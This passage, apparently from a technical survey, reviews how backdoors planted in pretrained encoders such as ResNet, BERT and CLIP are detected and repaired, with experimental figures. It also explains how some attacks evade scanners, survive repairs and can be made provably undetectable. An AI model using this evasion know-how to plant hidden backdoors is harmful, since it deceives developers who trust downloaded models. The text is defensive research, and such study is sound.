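The defender then checks whether any class has an unusually small patch. Let sₜ be the mask size for class t, and let MAD be the median distance of all the sizes from their median. The anomaly index is

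|sₜ − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

and an index above 2 for a small mask counts as evidence of a backdoor. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the masks for a five-class student cover 9, 48, 50, 52 and 55 pixels. The median is 50 and the MAD is 2, so the first class has an index of about 13.8. If its mask covered 46 pixels instead, the index would be 1.3 and the student would pass.

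Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that detection can depend on the student's classes. They planted a backdoor in an encoder, using a picture of the digit 1 from a set of house numbers as the target, and trained three students on it. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in the house-number student, which had an index of 2.18. It missed the backdoor in the STL-10 and road-sign students, which had no class for the digit 1 and had indices of 1.23 and 1.49. A developer who scanned either of those two would have wrongly concluded that the encoder was safe for other tasks.

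Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor even when the student has the target class. BadEncoder reports anomaly indices for three such students of 1.94 for road signs, 1.34 for house numbers and 1.25 for STL-10, all below the detection threshold. The two research groups' results for house numbers fall on opposite sides of that threshold, which suggests that detection can depend on details of training.

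Neural Cleanse also failed on student models with a latent backdoor, producing a pattern very different from the real trigger. The attack's designers think it failed because it searches from the pixels to the final label, while their attack manipulates features at a layer in between.

### Scanning an encoder that has no classes

Feng and colleagues built DECREE to scan the encoder directly. It relies on BadEncoder and similar attacks giving all triggered images nearly the same features. Adding the trigger to random images raised the average cosine similarity between their features from 0.24 to 0.99 in one backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

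The defender therefore needs no target label. They look for the smallest patch that makes the features of different images almost identical:

minimise Σ m, subject to average cos(f(A(x)), f(A(x′))) > 0.99,

where x and x′ range over a batch of clean images. DECREE then divides the size of the patch by the largest possible size and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1. The images need not come from the encoder's training data. STL-10 pictures worked for encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

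In the main test, DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of 111 clean ones. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders whose attacker had used captions as targets instead of a picture. Several captions can describe the same target, so the triggered images' features were less tightly grouped. Each scan of a small encoder took 15–20 seconds.

If backdoors are rare, most warnings can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Nobody knows how many public encoders are backdoored, but suppose it is one in 1,000. At these error rates, a scan of 100,000 encoders would flag about 99 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 1,800 clean ones, so only one warning in 19 would be real. A warning is a reason to choose another teacher or investigate further, but not proof of an attack.

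The high detection rate also reflects Feng and colleagues' choice to test only strong backdoors. Attacks that used a picture as the target had success rates of at least 99%. They acknowledge that DECREE can miss triggers spread across the whole image, and it doesn't handle text triggers. An attacker who knows about DECREE can also train the encoder to keep the features of triggered images apart from one another. In one test this raised the relative patch size to 0.14, above the threshold, but cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 69.9%.

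Another approach is to train a detector on examples of clean and backdoored models. MNTD feeds chosen inputs to many such models and learns to tell their outputs apart. BadEncoder trained 50 of these detectors, using 200 clean and 200 backdoored classifiers, and tested them on 20 students. Their average accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. A version for encoders reached 52% on six encoders.

More training examples might help, since the original MNTD work used up to 2,048 models of each kind. But Feng and colleagues point out that creating one backdoored encoder can take 48 hours. At that rate, creating 2,048 would take about 11 years on a single machine.

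IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, supported DECREE through its TrojAI programme. TrojAI also ran public competitions in which teams tried to identify backdoored models. The organisers gave teams labelled clean and backdoored models, made in much the same way as the test models. A developer with one downloaded teacher has no such examples, so a detector that scored well in the competitions may still miss an unfamiliar attack.

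### Faint and inactive triggers

Neural Cleanse and DECREE look for a small patch, but the trigger in Poison-then-Hide is a faint pattern across the whole image, and the attacker suppresses the backdoor before releasing the teacher. Jin and colleagues scanned five of these teachers and five students built from them, all ResNet-50s. DECREE flagged none of the ten. Neural Cleanse flagged one student, but the real target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious, so that detection may have been luck.

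Dormant Backdoor passed all seven defences that Li and colleagues tried, including Neural Cleanse, while BadNets failed all seven. They explain that the defences are designed for backdoors that are already active before fine-tuning. The paper reports passes and failures but no scores or false-alarm rates. CleanCLIP, one of the seven, normally repairs models, so it is unclear what passing it means.

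A developer should therefore scan the finished student as well as the teacher, using a method that can find faint patterns. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) describe one for CLIP classifiers in *CLIP-Inspector*. They designed it for companies that pay a provider to adapt CLIP by prompt tuning. This leaves both encoders frozen and trains a small network to adjust the sentences that name the classes. A dishonest provider can put a backdoor in this network, so scanning the encoders would not reveal it.

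The defender collects about 1,000 unlabelled pictures unrelated to the student's task. For each class c, they search for a pattern δ that minimises

−average of [s꜀(x + δ) − maxⱼ≠꜀ sⱼ(x + δ)],

where sⱼ is the student's score for class j and no pixel value may change by more than 4 out of 255. This raises the score for class c above that of its strongest rival. The search takes only 32 steps per class, so it tends to succeed quickly where a backdoor already exists and to make little progress elsewhere.

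The defender then measures how often the pattern works on new pictures and combines this with the average loss during the search:

S(c) = z(success rate) − z(loss),

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average for all classes. If the highest S is itself at least two standard deviations above the average S, the defender reports a backdoor and names that class as the target.

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly. The test used ten datasets, four attacks and clean models, so it probably included 40 backdoored models and 10 clean ones, and a detector that flagged every model would then have been right 40 times. A better measure is how often a method scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. CLIP-Inspector did so 97.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for Neural Cleanse and 68.7% for another trigger-reconstruction method.

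The reconstructed pattern also helps repair the model. Jindal and colleagues added it to correctly labeled images and briefly trained the model on them. This reduced the success rate of the attacker's own trigger to below 10% and changed clean accuracy by no more than about one percentage point.

Jin and colleagues adapted this method to fully fine-tuned CLIP students with their own backdoor. The method flagged all five students. Repair removed essentially the whole effect, cutting the attack's success rate to 2.15%, about the 2.2% expected from guessing among the task's 45 classes, with clean accuracy at 95.07%. This is the best result for any defence against Poison-then-Hide. However, they report no false-alarm rate for clean students in this setting, and the method applies only to CLIP.

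### Pruning inactive neurons

Fine-Pruning tries to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. The defender runs clean images through the model, measures how strongly each neuron responds, deletes the least active ones and fine-tunes what remains. This suits backdoors that rely on a separate trigger detector, like the third feature in the earlier road-sign example, which is always zero on clean signs. It works less well if the trigger activates neurons that the model also needs for ordinary images.

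The latent backdoor appears to be of the second kind. On the face-recognition student, its success rate began to fall only after the defender had removed a quarter of the neurons. By the end of the test, accuracy had dropped from about 92% to below 11.5%.

Pruning worked much better in the original tests of NeuBA. The table gives success rates for triggers aimed at each of two labels. The last column is accuracy, except for offensive posts and Enron spam, where it is the F1 score:

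| Student | Without pruning | With pruning | Clean score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 100% and 93.0% | 8.7% and 12.5% | 93.2 → 92.0 |
| BERT, offensive posts | 99.9% and 91.9% | 9.3% and 44.6% | 80.7 → 80.0 |
| BERT, Enron spam | 99.2% and 92.5% | 2.1% and 2.0% | 98.7 → 98.6 |
| VGG, waste sorting | 100% and 100% | 82.1% and 11.0% | 92.6 → 91.8 |
| VGG, cats and dogs | 100% and 100% | 8.5% and 24.2% | 96.1 → 91.0 |
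| VGG, road signs | 100% and 100% | 0.6% and 42.0% | 99.9 → 99.7 |

These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. For BERT, the researchers tried removing between 10% and 60% of the neurons and chose the amount that best resisted NeuBA while preserving accuracy. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they cannot tell which amount works best.

The same tests included two other repairs. Resetting BERT's final layer to random weights cut attack success rates on film reviews to 58.0% and 7.2% without reducing accuracy, but resetting the last layer of the VGG image network had almost no effect. Neural attention distillation, which trains the student to match the attention patterns of a separately fine-tuned copy, left most of the triggers working.

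### Copying a clean encoder or retraining on recovered triggers

MIMIC, from *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024), repairs an encoder by distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's features. It first estimates which layers carry the most information about the final features, then concentrates the copying on those layers. The paper reports that MIMIC greatly reduced the success of two attacks on self-supervised encoders using less than 5% of the clean data, and outperformed seven other repair methods.

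Jin and colleagues used a reference encoder as the model to copy, and trained the suspect encoder to minimise

1 − cos(v, v*) + 0.2 L꜀ + Σ wₗ ‖Aₗ − Aₗ*‖².

Here v and v* are the suspect and reference encoders' features for the same image. Aₗ and Aₗ* are maps of where layer l responds most strongly in the image, and the weight wₗ is larger for more informative layers. The small term L꜀ encourages similar features for noisy copies of the same image.

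The two references tested were a clean encoder and a pruned copy of the suspect one. The pruned copy is the more realistic choice, because a developer who had a trustworthy encoder of the same kind could adapt that one instead.

MARTINI reconstructs triggered examples and retrains the model to give them their correct labels. Its success depends on finding a pattern close enough to the real trigger. It failed against Poison-then-Hide, reducing accuracy from 92.21% to 61.97% while the attack's success rate stayed above 99%. The starting figures match those of the poisoned encoder before the attacker hid the backdoor, so Jin and colleagues seem to have tested MARTINI on an active backdoor.

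### Backdoors that return after a repair

Developers usually train a model further after repairing it, either because they have repaired the teacher and still need a student or because the repair has damaged accuracy. Jin and colleagues measured the success of Poison-then-Hide on ResNet-50 before and after this extra training, which used only clean satellite images:

| Repair | Model repaired | Success after repair | Success after further clean training |
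|---|---|---|---|
| None | Teacher | 0.01% | 87.05% |
| Fine-Pruning | Teacher | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| Fine-Pruning | Student | 20.13% | 47.63% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Teacher | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Student | 2.89% | 25.06% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Teacher | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Student | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MARTINI | Poisoned encoder | 99.85% | 81.50% |

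The teachers' low attack success rates immediately after repair are little evidence that it worked, because the attacker had already hidden the backdoor. The results for the pruned students are more informative. Pruning cut the attack's success rate from 87.05% to 20.13%, but also cut accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%. Further training restored accuracy to 92.38% but raised the attack's success rate to 47.63%, so a developer who measured only before the further training would have overestimated the repair.

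Some of these averages are imprecise. With the pruned MIMIC reference, the 95% confidence interval for repaired teachers was 47.49% plus or minus 25 points. But attack success rose after clean training in every row except MARTINI's, where it was already near 100%. A defender should therefore test a repair after the last round of training. Researchers can do this easily because they have the real trigger, but a developer can test only with a reconstructed one.

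It is not fully clear why these backdoors return. The repairs may suppress the trigger's effect on the output but leave some of the features that produced it, and training on the task may then make those features useful again. This would fit Jin and colleagues' suggestion that the backdoor shares features with the task. CLIP-Inspector's repair targets the trigger more directly, but the paper does not report whether the repair lasted through further training.

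### Filtering or correcting inputs

Some defences modify each input rather than the model's weights. The simplest is to blur images, which disrupts a carefully calculated trigger. On the face-recognition student model with a latent backdoor, blurring strong enough to push the attack's success rate below 20% also pushed accuracy on clean images below 65%.

PatchGuard is designed to guarantee correct labels for images that contain a patch. It uses networks in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a few features, and then masks the suspicious ones. Against BadEncoder, it lowered attack success rates to between 46% and 60%, but its certified accuracy, the share of test images for which it could guarantee a correct label regardless of the patch, was 0% on all three tasks.

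DeDe trains a decoder to rebuild an image from its feature vector. If a triggered speed-limit sign has the features of a stop sign, the decoder should produce something like a stop sign, and the mismatch with the original input reveals the attack. The defender rejects inputs with a large mismatch.

In Jin and colleagues' tests of Poison-then-Hide on ResNet-50, the DeDe filter rejected clean and triggered images at nearly the same rate. It kept only 21.19% of clean images. DeDe appeared to cut the attack's success from 87.05% to 17.68%, but 95.56% of the triggered images it kept still reached the target class, which implies that it kept about 18.5% of all triggered images. On CLIP, it kept about 11% of each.

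Chen and colleagues' Platonic Defense (June 2026) compares the suspect encoder with trusted ones. Large encoders trained separately tend to represent the same images as similar. If a trigger makes the suspect encoder represent an image of a dog like a truck while the trusted encoders still represent it like a dog, the mismatch reveals the attack. The defender needs no labels, examples of triggers, or access to the suspect encoder's weights.

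To measure agreement, the defender trains a network that converts each encoder's features into a common form and computes

agreement = α × average of cos(hₛ, hₖ) + β,

where hₛ comes from the suspect encoder, hₖ from trusted encoder k, and training sets α and β. The network learns to give high scores when all the features come from the same image and low scores when the suspect's features come from a different one. A second version corrects features instead of only judging them. It adds random noise to clean features and learns to recover them with the trusted encoders' help. In use, it moves a triggered image's features towards values that fit what the trusted encoders compute.

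With DINOv2 and Google's SigLIP2 as the trusted encoders, the correction reduced the average success rate of the seven attacks from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 77.47%. Other methods either left the attacks almost fully effective or, like DeDe, lost most of the clean accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the average gap in agreement between matched and mismatched features is at least as large as the mutual information between the suspect and trusted encoders. The proof assumes that the mismatched features come from a random other image, but an attacker can choose which features triggered inputs produce. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover those inputs, and the evidence on real attacks is experimental.

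The defence depends on the trusted encoders being clean. In a test with four trusted encoders, the attack never succeeded when all were clean. Corrupting SigLIP2 alone raised the success rate to 25.7%, corrupting SigLIP2 and DINOv2 raised it to 70.3%, and corrupting all four raised it to 100%. The defence also requires running several large networks for every input. As with MIMIC's clean reference, a developer might do better to train the head on a trusted encoder's features instead. The defence is most useful when the suspect encoder has a specialised ability that the trusted ones lack, but the encoders may then agree less even on clean images.

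### Undetectable backdoors

Better tools may catch many of these attacks, but detection has theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved two main results, each relying on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption.

An attacker can hide a backdoor from a defender who can only query the model by adding a digital signature check to a classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. Only the attacker has the secret signing key, so for anyone else, finding an input on which the altered model differs from the original would mean forging a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. A developer who downloads a teacher has its weights, though, and could in principle find the part of the network that does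 the checking.

The second result holds even when the defender can inspect all the weights, but it covers only certain simple models. One of them is a linear classifier trained on features of the form cos(2π(w·x + b)), where w and b are drawn at random. This resembles a student with a frozen encoder and a new head.

The attacker draws each w from a distribution that differs slightly from the ordinary random one and depends on a secret direction. Moving an input by a set amount in that direction reverses the sign of almost every feature. A linear head without a bias then reverses its decision, whatever weights it learned in honest training. Telling the altered weights from ordinary random ones would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible because the problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular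 grids of points in many dimensions.

If these assumptions hold, no efficient detector can catch every possible backdoor, but some backdoors can still be detected. BadEncoder leaves an unusually tight group of features that DECREE can find, and nobody has proved that Poison-then-Hide or Dormant Backdoor is hard to detect. The second result also relies on knowing exactly how honest weights are distributed. Its proof does not extend to a pretrained ResNet-50, whose weights have no such simple description.

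A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In the random-feature example, the developer could draw new random weights and retrain the head. The same approach applies to a pretrained encoder, but replacing one takes far more resources. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show that averaging a model's predictions over many noisy copies of an input can neutralise small triggers if the correct answer changes smoothly with the input.

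Ordinary fine-tuning is not guaranteed to repair a compromised teacher. An attacker can provably rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every weight, which means gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A developer who fine-tuned such a network might notice that its weights had not changed.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some simple tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. In a simple example, the correct answer is a linear function F, so F(x) = F(x + r) − F(r). Instead of giving the model x, which may contain a trigger, the defender picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query looks random on its own, so the trigger is unlikely to work in either. Recognising a face or a road sign is far from linear,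 and no comparable guarantee exists for the students that developers build from public encoders.
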